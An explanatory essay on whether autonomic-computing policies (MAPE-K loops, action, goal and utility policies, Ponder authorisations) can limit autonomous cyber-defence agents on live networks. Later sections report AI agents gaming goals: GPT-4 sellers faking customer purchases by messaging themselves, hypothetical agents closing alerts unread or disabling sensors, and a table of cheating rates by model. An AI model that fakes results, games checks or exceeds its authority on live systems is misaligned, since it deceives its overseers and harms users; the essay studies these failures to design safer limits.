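# Limiting what autonomous cyber-defence agents may do on live systems: do the policies of autonomic computing carry over?

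## What are a self-managing system and an autonomous cyber-defence agent?

Autonomic computing, which IBM launched in 2001, is an approach to building self-managing computer systems, which configure, tune, repair and protect themselves while human administrators set the objectives. An autonomous cyber-defence agent is a program that watches a network for intruders and acts against them, for instance by cutting an infected machine off from the rest, without waiting for a person to approve every step. Self-managing systems and defence agents both read the state of a system that people are using, judge whether something is wrong with it, and change it. Engineers of autonomic systems limited those changes with policies, which are written rules, goals or value functions. Many newer defence agents learn their behaviour through training instead, and how much of the policy-based method still works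 on them is an open question.

### The problem IBM set out to solve

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, told the National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the most important problem facing the computer industry. IBM published a manifesto that October, and Kephart and Chess (2003), who worked at the company, explained its reasoning in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. Companies were running applications with tens of millions of lines of code and connecting them to one another and to the internet. Skilled staff had to install, configure, tune and maintain these systems, which Kephart and Chess expected would soon be too complex for even the best staff to manage.

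Ganek and Corbi (2003), in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, cited estimates that a third to a half of a company's IT budget went on preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that operator error caused about 40 percent of outages. They attributed the errors to systems that were too hard to understand and decisions that had to be made in seconds, rather than to failings of the operators. IBM was selling the remedy, so the figures are better evidence of how the industry saw its position than of the exact costs.

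Autonomic computing is named after the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. An administrator would state what the system should achieve and leave the details to it. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who had introduced IBM's first autonomic project, said in November 2001 that the technology needed to manage itself. He wanted the right software, architecture and mechanisms for this, not "any far out AI project".

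### The MAPE-K loop

An autonomic system pairs a managed element, such as a server, a database or a printer, with an autonomic manager, the software component that looks after it. IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004) defines the two interfaces between them. The manager reads the element's state through a sensor and changes that state through an effector.

The manager runs a loop of four steps between sensor and effector. It first monitors, collecting details from the sensor and organising them into situations that may need attention. It then analyses each situation to determine whether anything should change. If so, it plans the change and executes the plan through the effector. The effector, as O'Reilly's *Foundations of Autonomic Computing* explains, translates the manager's commands into a form the managed element can process. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the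 system. The loop is usually called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.

Kephart and Chess illustrate self-management with an accounting system that upgrades itself by adding five software modules. Minutes later, automatic regression tests, which check that a program still produces correct output after a change, find faults in three of the modules, and the system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of which modules depend on which to identify which of the three caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer. The tests do the monitoring, the diagnosis is analysis, and the dependency map is knowledge. Returning to the old version needs little planning because a working earlier state exists.

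This example is an easy case, because a regression test shows fairly clearly whether an accounting module adds up correctly. A program that looks for intruders rarely has such a clear test, since it has to infer hostile intent from traces that legitimate work can also leave.

### Self-protection

IBM gave self-management four aims. In self-configuration, components install themselves and fit in with the rest of the system. In self-optimisation, the system tunes its own settings, of which a large database may have hundreds. In self-healing, it finds, diagnoses and repairs local faults. Today's defence agents developed directly from the fourth aim, self-protection.

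Kephart and Chess used "self-protecting" in two senses. A self-protecting system defends the whole against attacks and against cascading failures that self-healing has not corrected. It also uses early reports from its sensors to anticipate and prevent problems. Ganek and Corbi were more concrete. They described a system that controls who has access to what, detects intrusions, reports and prevents them as they happen, and keeps backups as secure as the original. This was still a plan in 2003, when firewalls and intrusion-detection tools existed but people still decided how to respond to an attack.

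The IBM researchers also recognised that the manager itself would make an attractive target. White, Hanson and colleagues (2004), in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, required every component to communicate only through its declared interfaces, so that no other component could manipulate its internals. They considered this rule critical to self-protection, but it does not prevent attacks made through a declared interface. Policies, which in their scheme ranged from if-then rules to numerical rankings of outcomes, arrive through such an interface, and Kephart and Chess warned that an attacker who altered a high-level policy could gain much greater leverage than on a conventional system.

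### How defence agents choose their actions

The agents that now do this work differ most in how they choose an action. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds in *COHORT*.

A scripted agent follows a fixed sequence of steps and does no reasoning while it runs. Much commercial security software works this way, using "playbooks" that specialists write for known attack patterns. A planning agent keeps a model of its goals and the network's current state, and uses it to plan a sequence of actions as the situation develops. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulated network, using a numerical reward that measures how well it has done. Its choices are hard to explain, and what it learns on one network transfers poorly to another. The fourth kind uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text. It can apply general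 knowledge to an unfamiliar network, and can propose, criticise and explain actions in ordinary language.

Reinforcement-learning and language-model agents are both learned agents, meaning that their choices come from training rather than written rules. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the learned behaviour a "policy", but in autonomic computing a policy is something that one person can write down and another can read. Kephart and Chess, researchers at IBM, expected autonomic systems to experiment with their own settings and learn to make better choices, but a language model that writes firewall commands goes well beyond adjusting settings.

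Frydman and colleagues built a system that does this. One language-model agent suggests a defence against an attack that has already been observed, such as a firewall rule, a routing change or stricter settings on a machine. A second agent turns the suggestion into commands for real network devices, and a third criticises the commands before they take effect. In an evaluation of 1,782 attempts, an attempt succeeded if the resulting change hindered the attack and left the network connected. This team of agents succeeded 46.7 percent of the time, while a single agent with the same model and tools succeeded 10.7 percent of the time.

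The researchers ran all of this in an emulator, a virtual network that runs the device makers' own software, and left deployment on a live network to people. That was the right decision, since more than half the changes failed. Their check for harm was also limited to a ping on the local network and a web request to the internet, so a change could pass both and still break an application that neither one tests.

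### What they do to live systems

A defensive action that limits an intrusion is called containment. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) lists responses ranging from watching to rewriting a network's rules. The table below adds patching and hardening to that list and gives the consequences of each response if the alarm is false.

| Response | What changes on the live system | Who pays if the alarm was false |
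|---|---|---|
| Observe or alert | Nothing; an analyst gets a message | The analyst, in time |
| Throttle | Traffic from an account or address slows down | Legitimate users, who find the service sluggish |
| Isolate | A machine loses its network connection | Everyone whose work depends on the machine |
| Terminate | A session or running program ends | Users who lose unsaved work |
| Revoke | A password, access token or account stops working | People and programs that log in with it |
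| Modify policy | Firewall or access rules change | Anyone whose traffic the new rule catches |
| Patch or harden | Software or settings change to close a weakness | Users of whatever the change breaks |

Kang and colleagues write that fully unattended cyber-defence is not yet common practice, although people and automated tools increasingly share the work within set limits.

### Defenders already use IBM's vocabulary

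In *Set of ACR development guidelines*, a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Ali and Fransen (2025) describe a subsystem that lets a larger system anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to cyberattacks without direct human control. They draw it as a MAPE-K loop around a managed element, as IBM did. They name four capabilities that make a system autonomous and assign each to a part of the loop. Awareness belongs to monitoring and knowledge, decision making to analysis and planning, and actuation to execution. Adaptation involves the whole loop, because the system changes its behaviour as it learns from outcomes.

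The shared vocabulary makes old and new systems easier to compare, but it can also mislead, because a box marked "plan" in a diagram looks the same whether it contains forty written rules or a language model.

Ali and Fransen consider scripts a better choice than autonomy where conditions are stable and engineers know the inputs and outcomes in advance, since autonomy would only make the system harder to understand and maintain. Elsewhere they argue for autonomy because modern infrastructure is large, skilled staff are scarce and, above all, most responses still happen at human speed when attacks increasingly run at machine speed.

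The British government takes the same view about speed. On 7 July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, set out plans for a national system of defence agents called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the NCSC's reason, which is that with AI "activities that once took weeks can now take minutes". According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, "red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, and the organisations that own the systems would control both.

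Much of this does not exist yet. The plan calls for six functions, some of which the NCSC concedes need significant research. Automated scanning of British networks is already available in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities is not. The NCSC attached no timeline to the July plan, though Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reported that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had spoken in May of a capability in operation within five years.

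Practitioners also had doubts. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse pointed out that organisations breached today have mostly failed at basics such as strong passwords and correct configuration, and seldom fall to sophisticated AI-driven attacks. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it weakens the argument from speed less, because an automated attacker can also exploit a weak password quickly. The NCSC has since become more insistent, publishing a post in December 2026 titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

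### Action authority and the migration case

Under the Cyber Shield plan, system owners would authorise agents to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes", according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. An owner who does this grants an agent action authority, which is the set of changes it may make to a live system without first asking a human.

IBM's early plans already included the idea of action authority, though not the term. Ganek and Corbi described five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully autonomic. At the third level, the system recommends actions, and staff approve and start them. Action authority begins at the fourth level, where the system takes the actions itself. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over lower-level decisions first, and more as their trust in the technology grew.

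An agent's authority can be much narrower than what it is technically able to do. An agent logged in to a firewall as an administrator can rewrite every rule, even if the owner has authorised the agent only to block a list of known malicious domains.

Kang and colleagues use a hypothetical case to illustrate a scheme, adapted from the regulation of self-driving cars, for declaring where an agent may act alone. The case shows how hard it is to draw that boundary well. Staff are moving data in bulk, with approval, and the migration renames a large number of files on a critical application server. The agent watching the server has authority to contain threats, but nobody has told it about the migration. Ransomware often renames files as it encrypts them, so the renaming looks like an attack. In the original scenario, the agent isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes an account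 that software uses to log in, which disrupts a service that customers rely on.

The agent in this case is correct that files are being renamed, and on most days that would be a good reason to isolate the machine. Delay also carries a risk. Had the cause been ransomware, more files would have been lost with every minute spent seeking approval.

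## How did policies limit what an autonomic manager could do?

The agent in the migration case had authority to contain threats but no rule about approved maintenance. In autonomic computing, an engineer would have added the missing rule as a policy, perhaps one that forbids isolating a server during a registered migration. Damianou, Bandara and colleagues (2002) explain in *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* that policies are attractive because administrators can change them to alter a system's behaviour without recoding or stopping it. A policy is a standing rule, such as one about when to isolate machines, so a one-off order to isolate a particular machine does not count.

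### Action, goal and utility policies

Kephart and Walsh, two IBM researchers, distinguished three types of policy in 2004, and White and colleagues built them into their architecture. Calinescu, in *Run-Time Connector Synthesis for Autonomic Systems of Systems*, later gave the types formal definitions. These start by dividing what the manager deals with into two parts. The state, *s*, is everything the manager can read but not change, such as the number of requests arriving. The configuration, *c*, is everything it can both read and change, such as a program's share of processor time. If *S* is the set of all possible states and *C* the set of all possible configurations, the types are:

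- An action policy is a function from *S* × *C* to *C*. For certain combinations of state and configuration, it gives the new configuration. For all the others it gives no instruction.
- A goal policy is a function from *S* × *C* to {true, false}. It sorts every combination into acceptable and unacceptable, and the manager has to keep the system among the acceptable ones.
- A utility policy is a function from *S* × *C* to the real numbers. It gives every combination a value, and the manager looks for the configuration with the highest.

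The manager may also have a model of how the system behaves, which predicts the next state from the current state and a chosen configuration. Calinescu points out that an action policy works even if this model is empty. Goal and utility policies need the model, because the manager has to work out for itself which change will lead to an acceptable or valuable state.

### One slow server under each policy

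White and colleagues illustrate the types with a server that has a two-second limit on response time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a web server has 40 percent of a machine's processor time and takes 2.5 seconds to answer a request. Doubling its share would halve the response time, but other programs on the machine need processor time too.

Under the action policy, the manager increases the processor share by 5 percentage points if the response time exceeds 2 seconds. It measures 2.5 seconds and raises the share to 45 percent. It then measures 2.2 seconds, raises the share to 50 percent, measures 2.0 seconds and stops. The engineer who wrote the rule, not the manager, predicted that this would work, judging that processor time was the bottleneck and that 5 points was a safe step. Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, object that rule-writers therefore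 need an intimate knowledge of low-level details, which autonomic computing was supposed to spare them. In return, anyone who reads the rule knows what the manager will do.

The goal policy requires a response time of no more than 2 seconds but does not mention processor time, so the manager needs a model that connects the two. From the model it can calculate that any share of 50 percent or more meets the limit, and it may choose 50 or 80 percent, since the policy does not rank one above the other. Huebscher and McCann (2008) explain in *A survey of Autonomic Computing* that a goal policy also gives no guidance when the manager cannot reach any acceptable state. If traffic doubled and only 80 percent of the processor were available, the best possible response time would be 2.5 seconds, and the policy would not rank that above 10 seconds, since neither would meet the goal.

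A utility policy needs prices. In this example, each second of response time costs the owner €36 an hour in lost business, and each percentage point of processor time costs €1 an hour in delayed work elsewhere. The utility is the negative of the total cost. The last column of the table shows the result if the other work becomes more urgent and each percentage point of processor time costs €4 an hour.

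| Processor share | Predicted response time | Meets the 2-second goal? | Hourly cost at €1 a point | Hourly cost at €4 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 s | No | €150 | €240 |
| 40% | 2.5 s | No | €130 | €250 |
| 50% | 2.0 s | Yes | €122 | €272 |
| 60% | 1.7 s | Yes | €120 | €300 |
| 80% | 1.25 s | Yes | €125 | €365 |

At €1 a point, the manager chooses 60 percent. At €4, it chooses 30 percent and lets the response time rise to 3.3 seconds. This is correct behaviour under the utility policy, which penalises slowness but sets no two-second limit.

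Each step up from action to goal to utility therefore gives the manager more discretion and makes it more dependent on its model. Suppose the bottleneck is a slow database, so extra processor time doesn't help. Under the action policy, the manager adds 5 points at a time until none are left, which is useless but easy to foresee from the rule. Under the goal or utility policy, its mistake depends on the model's predictions, which nobody can learn by reading the policy.

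### Hard limits inside a utility policy

An engineer can put a firm limit back into a utility policy by giving forbidden states a value so low that no gain could offset it. In Calinescu's example, a data centre divides its servers among several services, and any allocation that uses more servers than exist has a value of minus infinity.

Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, illustrates a difficulty with such limits using a data centre that must save energy on cooling without letting any of ten temperature sensors exceed a maximum. If utility drops to zero whenever one sensor is too hot, a room with one hot sensor scores the same as a room with ten, although most administrators would much prefer the first. Kephart replaces the sudden drop with a smooth curve. The manager can then rank bad situations sensibly, but the maximum is no longer a strict limit, because enough energy savings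 could in principle justify exceeding it. Someone who caps how many servers a defence agent may isolate at once faces the same choice between a strict limit and a gradual penalty.

Writing the values down is also hard. Huebscher and McCann note that everything that should influence the decision needs a number, and Kephart (2005) concedes in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* that people find utility functions difficult and awkward to specify.

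Utility policies nevertheless worked in practice, at least for allocating servers. Walsh and colleagues describe an IBM prototype in which two applications competed for three servers. Each application's manager searched for the settings with the highest predicted utility and adjusted them on a scale of seconds, while a central arbiter moved servers between the applications on a scale of minutes. Where developers could not write an accurate performance model, the design allowed the manager to learn one from observation, but people still chose the values and the settings that the manager could change. IBM later used the approach in commercial products. None of this tested the policies against an adversary, and a bad allocation of servers does much less harm than wrongly cutting off a hospital's records system.

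### What a manager must do and what it may do

*Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) distinguishes obligation policies from authorisation policies. An obligation policy specifies what a manager must or must not do to a set of targets, while an authorisation policy specifies what it is permitted or forbidden to do to them.

Damianou and colleagues give an example of containment written as an action policy in Ponder, a policy language that came out of about ten years of work at Imperial College London. After three consecutive failed logins under the same user name, the security administrator, which can be a person or a program, must disable the account and log the event. A security product today could plausibly include the same rule. The obligation does not itself grant the right to disable accounts; that right requires a separate authorisation policy. Authorisations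 can also be negative, and can depend on the time of day. Another of their examples forbids trainee engineers to run performance tests on routers between nine and five.

The separation matters because different components can apply the two kinds of rule. Damianou, Dulay and colleagues explain in *The Ponder policy specification language* that authorisation policies map onto the access controls of firewalls, operating systems and databases. A firewall can therefore refuse a request from a manager that has no permission, even if the manager's own rules require it. Ponder also has refrain policies, which a manager applies to itself and which forbid actions it otherwise has permission to take. If a fault or an intruder changes the manager's code, the refrain policies may stop working while the firewall still enforces its authorisation policies.

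### When policies conflict

Large systems may have millions of users and devices, so administrators write policies for groups rather than individuals. The groups overlap, so policies that make sense separately can contradict each other. Lupu and Sloman describe several kinds of conflict. An obligation may require an action that an authorisation policy forbids. One authorisation may permit what another prohibits. Two permissions may be harmless individually but break a wider principle together, for example by letting the same manager approve payments and sign the cheques.

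They considered it neither possible nor desirable to stop groups from overlapping, and many overlaps cause no trouble. Their analysis tool checks for overlaps and uses precedence between policies to select which ones to show to a person. For example, if a rule about one server takes precedence over a rule about all servers, nobody needs to rewrite either rule. In the migration case, such a check could have compared a duty to contain suspected ransomware with a ban on isolating servers during maintenance before either was in force, if someone had written the ban.

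Some conflicts between individually reasonable rules appear only while the system is running. Huebscher and McCann give the example of a web server and an application server that both need more resources on a busy day, when there are not enough for both. They conclude that a person may have to settle such cases as they arise. White and colleagues instead make the component that receives contradictory requests responsible for resolving them, though it may ask other components for help.

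Even recognising a conflict can be difficult. Kephart (2005) describes a database that has to answer a certain number of queries a minute and complete a full backup every 24 hours. One part of its manager calculates that the queries need 25 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more memory. Another part calculates that the backup must start immediately and run at high priority. A simple comparison cannot show whether these plans are compatible, because they are expressed in different terms. Kephart suggests expressing such objectives in terms of utility. The manager could then choose between the queries and the backup, but someone would still have to decide how much utility a late backup has.

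### The limits around the policies

Policies determined when a manager would use an operation, but they did not define the operation. Damianou and colleagues write that a policy sets the conditions for invoking "predefined operations or actions" and does not change what those operations do. Some researchers had instead tried writing policies as scripts or small programs that could add new functions to a network. Damianou and colleagues warn that malicious or badly tested code could damage the network, and that it is hard to tell whether two programs contradict each other. Many researchers preferred to write policies as rules for this reason. A language model that writes its own firewall commands is closer to these scripts than to rules that invoke predefined operations.

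Calinescu's definitions build the same limit into the system's description, where every parameter has a list or range of possible values and is labelled read-only or read-write. In the data-centre example, the manager can read the number of servers and each service's priority and workload, but it can write only the division of servers among services, so no policy, however badly written, can make it switch off a firewall. Calinescu wanted to make such systems more flexible by generating new interfaces while they run, so that people could combine them in unforeseen ways. Each generated interface still has a declared set of parameters, with a label for each one.

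White and colleagues added limits on how the components of a system treat each other. A component must reject any request that would violate its policies or existing agreements. If someone proposes a new policy that conflicts with those already in force, the component must refuse it or propose an alternative. Directives from a managing component arrive in the same way as ordinary requests. The receiving component checks whether the sender has enough authority for the request to count as a command, so the sender may "expect, but not assume" that it will comply. The receiving component therefore provides a second check on a faulty manager.

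The right to install policies was also limited. One administrative component might be allowed to replace any policy, while another could add only policies for monitoring and alerts. For particularly sensitive operations, one suggestion was to require several components to agree, so that an attacker who had taken over one could not carry out the operation alone.

All of this depends on the rule that components communicate only through their declared interfaces, which White and colleagues call interaction integrity. They wanted the rule for self-protection and also for reliability, since a component cannot guarantee a level of service if others can alter its internals. The rule is also essential for limiting authority, because it leaves no undeclared ways to reach a component. If a manager had an undeclared route to a firewall, a policy on the declared route would not restrain it.

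### Policies as a defence and as a target

In *Security in an autonomic computing environment* (2003), Chess, Palmer and White examined how explicit policies would affect an intruder. In a conventional system, an intruder who plants a back door in the program can use it to send out any data it can identify. In their design, the autonomic manager controls everything going in and out of the element it manages, and it would typically block the transmission because the security policy does not allow it.

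An intruder who can change the policies gains the extra leverage that Kephart and Chess warned about. A conventional implant that emails stolen files to a fixed address fails when the address closes or a gateway blocks the messages. If the intruder instead adds a policy that requires regular delivery of the files, the component will use all its resources to deliver them and will adapt to obstacles. Chess and colleagues regarded preventing this as an important part of autonomic security. The limited rights to install policies that White and colleagues described a year later partly address the problem, because an intruder who stole the credentials of a component that can add only alert policies could not use them to add a delivery policy.

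Chess and colleagues also said that a self-managing system has to be secure in every configuration it might put itself into. An engineer can check this fairly easily for the server that gains 5 points of processor time at each step, but it is much harder to check for a manager that searches thousands of combinations for the one with the highest utility. Chess and colleagues acknowledged that specifying exactly what a program may do is complex and error-prone, and they listed automatic handling of policy conflicts among the problems that still needed considerable invention.

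Chess and colleagues' best evidence that automated defence could work was a 1990s antivirus system. It collected suspicious files, got any virus in them to spread inside a protected environment, worked out how to detect and remove the virus, tested the result and distributed it. Experts, including some who were building the system, doubted that it could match skilled people. Chess and colleagues report that it did as well or better on typical viruses, and that its detection patterns caused fewer false alarms. When automatic analysis failed, the system passed the virus to a human expert. Organisations could also choose to have an administrator confirm each file before it was sent for analysis. This is IBM's account of technology its own researchers had developed. It covers one narrow task whose output the system could test before release, whereas isolating a live server offers no comparable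 chance to test first.

### Five assumptions behind the limits

The five conditions below for policies to keep a manager within bounds are inferred from the designs of IBM and Imperial College, neither of which published such a list. A defence agent may break each condition separately.

1. **Every action is a listed operation.** A rule that permits an action has to identify it. Engineers could write such rules for autonomic managers because the effectors offered a known set of operations, each with known parameters. The limit on a manager's authority was only as good as this list.

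2. **The effects of each action can be modelled.** The engineer predicts them when writing an action policy, and the manager predicts them when following a goal or utility policy. Huebscher and McCann describe systems that try a change on a model first and carry it out only if the model remains in an acceptable state. This guarantees safety only if the model matches the real system. The model also lags behind, so a manager may respond to an overload that has already passed.

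3. **Observations are honest.** The conditions in a policy refer to measurements, and most of the designs allow for measurements that are noisy or late rather than deliberately misleading. Chess and colleagues were an exception. They called protection against false information a mostly unsolved problem and expected, in the short term, to have people specify which sources a system could trust. Even accurate measurements can serve an attacker. Under the Ponder login rule, anyone who enters three wrong passwords can get someone else's account disabled.

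4. **Code applies the policy as written.** A rule engine that receives the same rule and the same measurements produces the same action, which is why people could learn about a manager's behaviour by reading its policies. People do not follow rules so literally. Kephart (2005) takes the rule "update the operating system every four months" and points out that an administrator might well postpone the update if the system were overloaded or other software were incompatible. An agent that makes such allowances may behave more sensibly, but the text of the policy then no longer settles what it will do.

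5. **A human can take over in time.** People were there to resolve conflicts that appeared at run time, analyse viruses that defeated the software and confirm sensitive actions, and IBM's architecture included a manual manager, a person doing the loop's work from a console. An arbiter that moves servers every few minutes leaves time for this. Chess and colleagues recognised that security would leave less, because threats spread so quickly.

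## What changes when the agent's actions are not listed in advance?

IBM's architecture does not exclude learned agents. White and colleagues specified how a component must behave towards other components, but not its internal structure. It may use written rules or a neural network, as long as it keeps to its policies and declared interfaces. On this view, the old policies carry over unchanged because they limit what passes through the interface, however the component reaches its decisions.

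Nascimento, Alencar and Cowan (2023), in *Self-Adaptive Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multiagent Systems*, tried the substitution with a language model, keeping the sensors and effectors of the MAPE-K loop and giving the analysis, planning and knowledge to OpenAI's GPT-4. Such an agent could also use an interface from the old architecture, recommended by White and colleagues, through which one component can query another for its planned outages, including partial ones. In the migration case, the defence agent could have queried the application server before isolating it, if somebody had registered the migration there.

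### A learned manager that could only move servers

IBM had put a learned agent inside an autonomic manager long before that. *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation* (Tesauro, Jong and colleagues, 2006) describes a prototype data centre with eight servers and three applications: two simulated trading websites and a batch of long calculations. Every five seconds, each application's manager reported its expected revenue with each possible number of servers. An arbiter then chose the division of servers with the highest total. Since each trading site had to keep at least one server, there were only 28 possible divisions.

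A reinforcement learner produced the trading sites' estimates. It calculated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of having *a* servers when the application is in state *s*, and adjusted each estimate towards this target:

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the revenue from the current five seconds, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the learner's estimate of the value from the next interval onwards, and γ is the discount on future value, which the researchers set at 0.5. If a site earned 40 now and the next estimate was 60, the target would be 70. The state included the previous number of servers so that the learner could learn the cost of moving them.

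The researchers did not let the learner learn by trial and error on the running system, where its early choices might have been unacceptably poor. Instead, a conventional queuing model, which predicts delays from the rate at which requests arrive, first ran the data centre, and the learner trained on the records. With the learner's estimates, the data centre earned 10 to 12 percent more than with the best queuing models. The gain rose to between 16 and 28 percent when a reassigned server took 4.5 seconds to become available.

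An administrator cannot read a neural network the way they can read a rule. That was tolerable here because the network could do no worse than choose the worst of 28 divisions. The researchers also ran an allocator that chose at random, and under one pattern of traffic its average score was minus 23, meaning that penalties exceeded payments. It still could not disable an account or close a firewall port, because the arbiter had no such operation. The manager's internals hardly mattered because its interface was so narrow, but defence agents often have much wider interfaces.

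### From a catalogue to a command line

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. Most reinforcement-learning defenders choose from a fixed list, as the IBM arbiter did, though their list is longer. They train in simulators, where a defence is a programmed change from one abstract state to another, as Frydman and colleagues describe. When the agent selects "isolate" and "machine 12", the program marks machine 12 as isolated. Because programmers had to write each of these operations, a complete list exists. An action policy can name any action on the list and attach a condition to it, and an engineer can check the policy against the whole list.

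Listing the agent's actions in advance guarantees less on a live network than in a simulator, because somebody has to translate "isolate" into commands for a particular firewall or switch, and the side effects of those commands cannot be seen in a simulator. The policy limits how often the agent isolates machines, but the harm from each isolation depends on the commands used.

A language-model agent may instead work through typed tools, which are functions that programmers write and the model calls. "Typed" means that each parameter has a declared form, such as a number or a network address. Suppose one tool blocks traffic from a range of internet addresses. IPv4, the older and still common addressing system, has about 8.6 billion standard ranges, from a single address to all of them. The same tool can therefore block one suspicious machine or cut the company off from the internet.

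An action policy can still set bounds on the parameters. It might forbid any range of more than 256 addresses and any range that includes the company's payment provider. Nobody can inspect 8.6 billion calls, but an engineer can reason about what the bounds exclude. Such bounds stop working where a parameter accepts free text. A database query, for example, is a small program, so an engineer who knows that the agent will call the query tool still knows little about what the query will do.

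An agent with a command line, or with permission to write and run code, has no predefined list of actions. Frydman and colleagues cap the number of commands that their command-writing agent may issue in each cycle. This limits the amount of change but not the kind, and a single command can delete a network route that a whole office depends on. A policy that forbids particular commands has to recognise them by their text, but differently written commands can have the same effect. For example, a ban on the delete command does not match a five-line script that overwrites the same files with zeros.

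When an agent's actions are not listed in advance, a policy can name only the things they act on. Files, devices and accounts exist even if nobody has listed the commands that could change them, so an authorisation policy can still forbid the agent's login from accessing the payroll database. An enforcement point outside the agent must apply this policy.

Owners have a reason to accept this loss. Playbooks do not devise new controls for a particular intruder, and Frydman and colleagues point out that experts typically take weeks to do so. An unforeseen attack may require an operation that is not in the catalogue. A team can add operations after each such incident, but only as fast as people can work.

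### Approving each action does not approve the sequence

Even with a fixed catalogue of actions, the possible sequences are hard to review. An agent with 8 operations on a network of 50 machines has 400 possible single actions, which a security team could review in a working day at one a minute. But an agent usually responds to an intrusion with several actions in a row, and each further action multiplies the number of possible sequences by 400.

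| Actions in the sequence | Possible sequences | Time to review them at one a minute, without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 160,000 | 111 days |
| 3 | 64 million | 122 years |
| 4 | 25.6 billion | 49,000 years |
| 5 | 10.24 trillion | 19 million years |

The table overstates the work, because isolating machine A and then machine B usually has the same result as isolating B and then A. If neither order nor repetition counted, there would still be about 83 billion sets of five actions, and reviewing them would take 158,000 years.

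Actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If two database servers hold copies of the same records, the agent can isolate either one without interrupting the service, but isolating both stops it. A team that approved each action separately has not decided whether the agent may do both. Limits on parameters have the same weakness, because an agent that may block only 256 addresses per call can still block 65,536 addresses in 256 calls.

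In principle, autonomic managers faced just as many combinations of actions. But an action policy determined which combinations would occur, so an engineer could work out every step from the rule, as with the slow web server. A learned agent with 400 permitted actions has no rule to trace, so every permitted sequence remains possible, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

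Tesauro and colleagues observed a small version of this problem, caused by the conventional queuing model. Under very heavy load, the model's estimates made the arbiter switch one trading site back and forth between seven servers and one. Both allocations were on the list, and each had the highest predicted value when the arbiter chose it. But a reassigned server was out of use for 4.5 of the next 5 seconds, so the constant switching lost a great deal of revenue. The learner took the previous allocation into account and kept the site at five servers, so training can remove a bad sequence of actions as well as introduce one.

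Policies can deal with combinations of changes that somebody has foreseen. An action policy can depend on the current configuration, so an engineer can write a rule against isolating a database server whose copy is already isolated, or cap the number of machines isolated at once. Frydman and colleagues looked for unforeseen combinations by leaving each approved change in place on the emulated network while they tested the next. The first four changes together stopped 52 percent of the attacker's steps, and further changes added little. This is a better test than trying each change on a fresh network, but it covers only the combinations the agents happened to build up.

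### Goals leave the means open

If nobody can list the actions in advance, the obvious alternative is to specify the result. White and colleagues considered goal policies more powerful than action policies because they let a person direct a component without knowing in detail how it works. A language model can plan for a wide range of goals, and its owner can write them in plain English, such as "stop the ransomware and keep the file server running".

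A goal policy is dangerous because it permits every state it does not exclude, however the system got there. If the goal is that no machine contacts a known malicious address, switching off every machine achieves it. If the goal is an empty queue of alerts, an agent can close the alerts unread or disable the sensor that raises them. An autonomic manager with an equally careless goal could do these things only if an engineer had given it the operations. An owner who replaces action policies with a goal, and a fixed catalogue of operations with a command line, removes both the rules on which actions to take and the engineer's limit on which are available.

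Nascimento and colleagues saw agents meet a goal by unwanted means in a simulated book market. Three GPT-4 agents each had a book to sell, and two others each had to buy one. The sellers had instructions to maximise their earnings and a warning that any seller without a sale after three rounds would lose. An agent acted by naming a recipient and writing a message. Some sellers named themselves as the recipient and posed as customers, which produced confirmations of purchases that no customer had made. One sent itself a $25 offer in the name of one of the buyers.

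The message format was in effect a tool with two free parameters, and nobody had excluded the sender's own name from the first. The researchers called the behaviour unexpected and undesired, but also took it as a sign that their approach let new behaviours emerge. They suggested adding a separate planning component that would, for instance, restrict the agents to answering specific, identified agents. This would limit a parameter, as an action policy does. Because the experiment used a toy market and GPT-4, now an old model, it helps explain the mechanism but does not show how often current agents behave this way.

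Frydman and colleagues anticipated the same kind of shortcut in network defence. An agent could have scored well by cutting the channel that carried the simulated attacker's orders, while leaving the data as exposed as before. They ran that channel outside the part of the network that the agent could change, so an agent earned credit against data theft only by blocking the theft itself. Removing this one shortcut made the goal safer to use.

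### How often agents take unwanted shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Researchers also call it cheating, often without implying that the agent intends to deceive anyone. The most current rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the same test.

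| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
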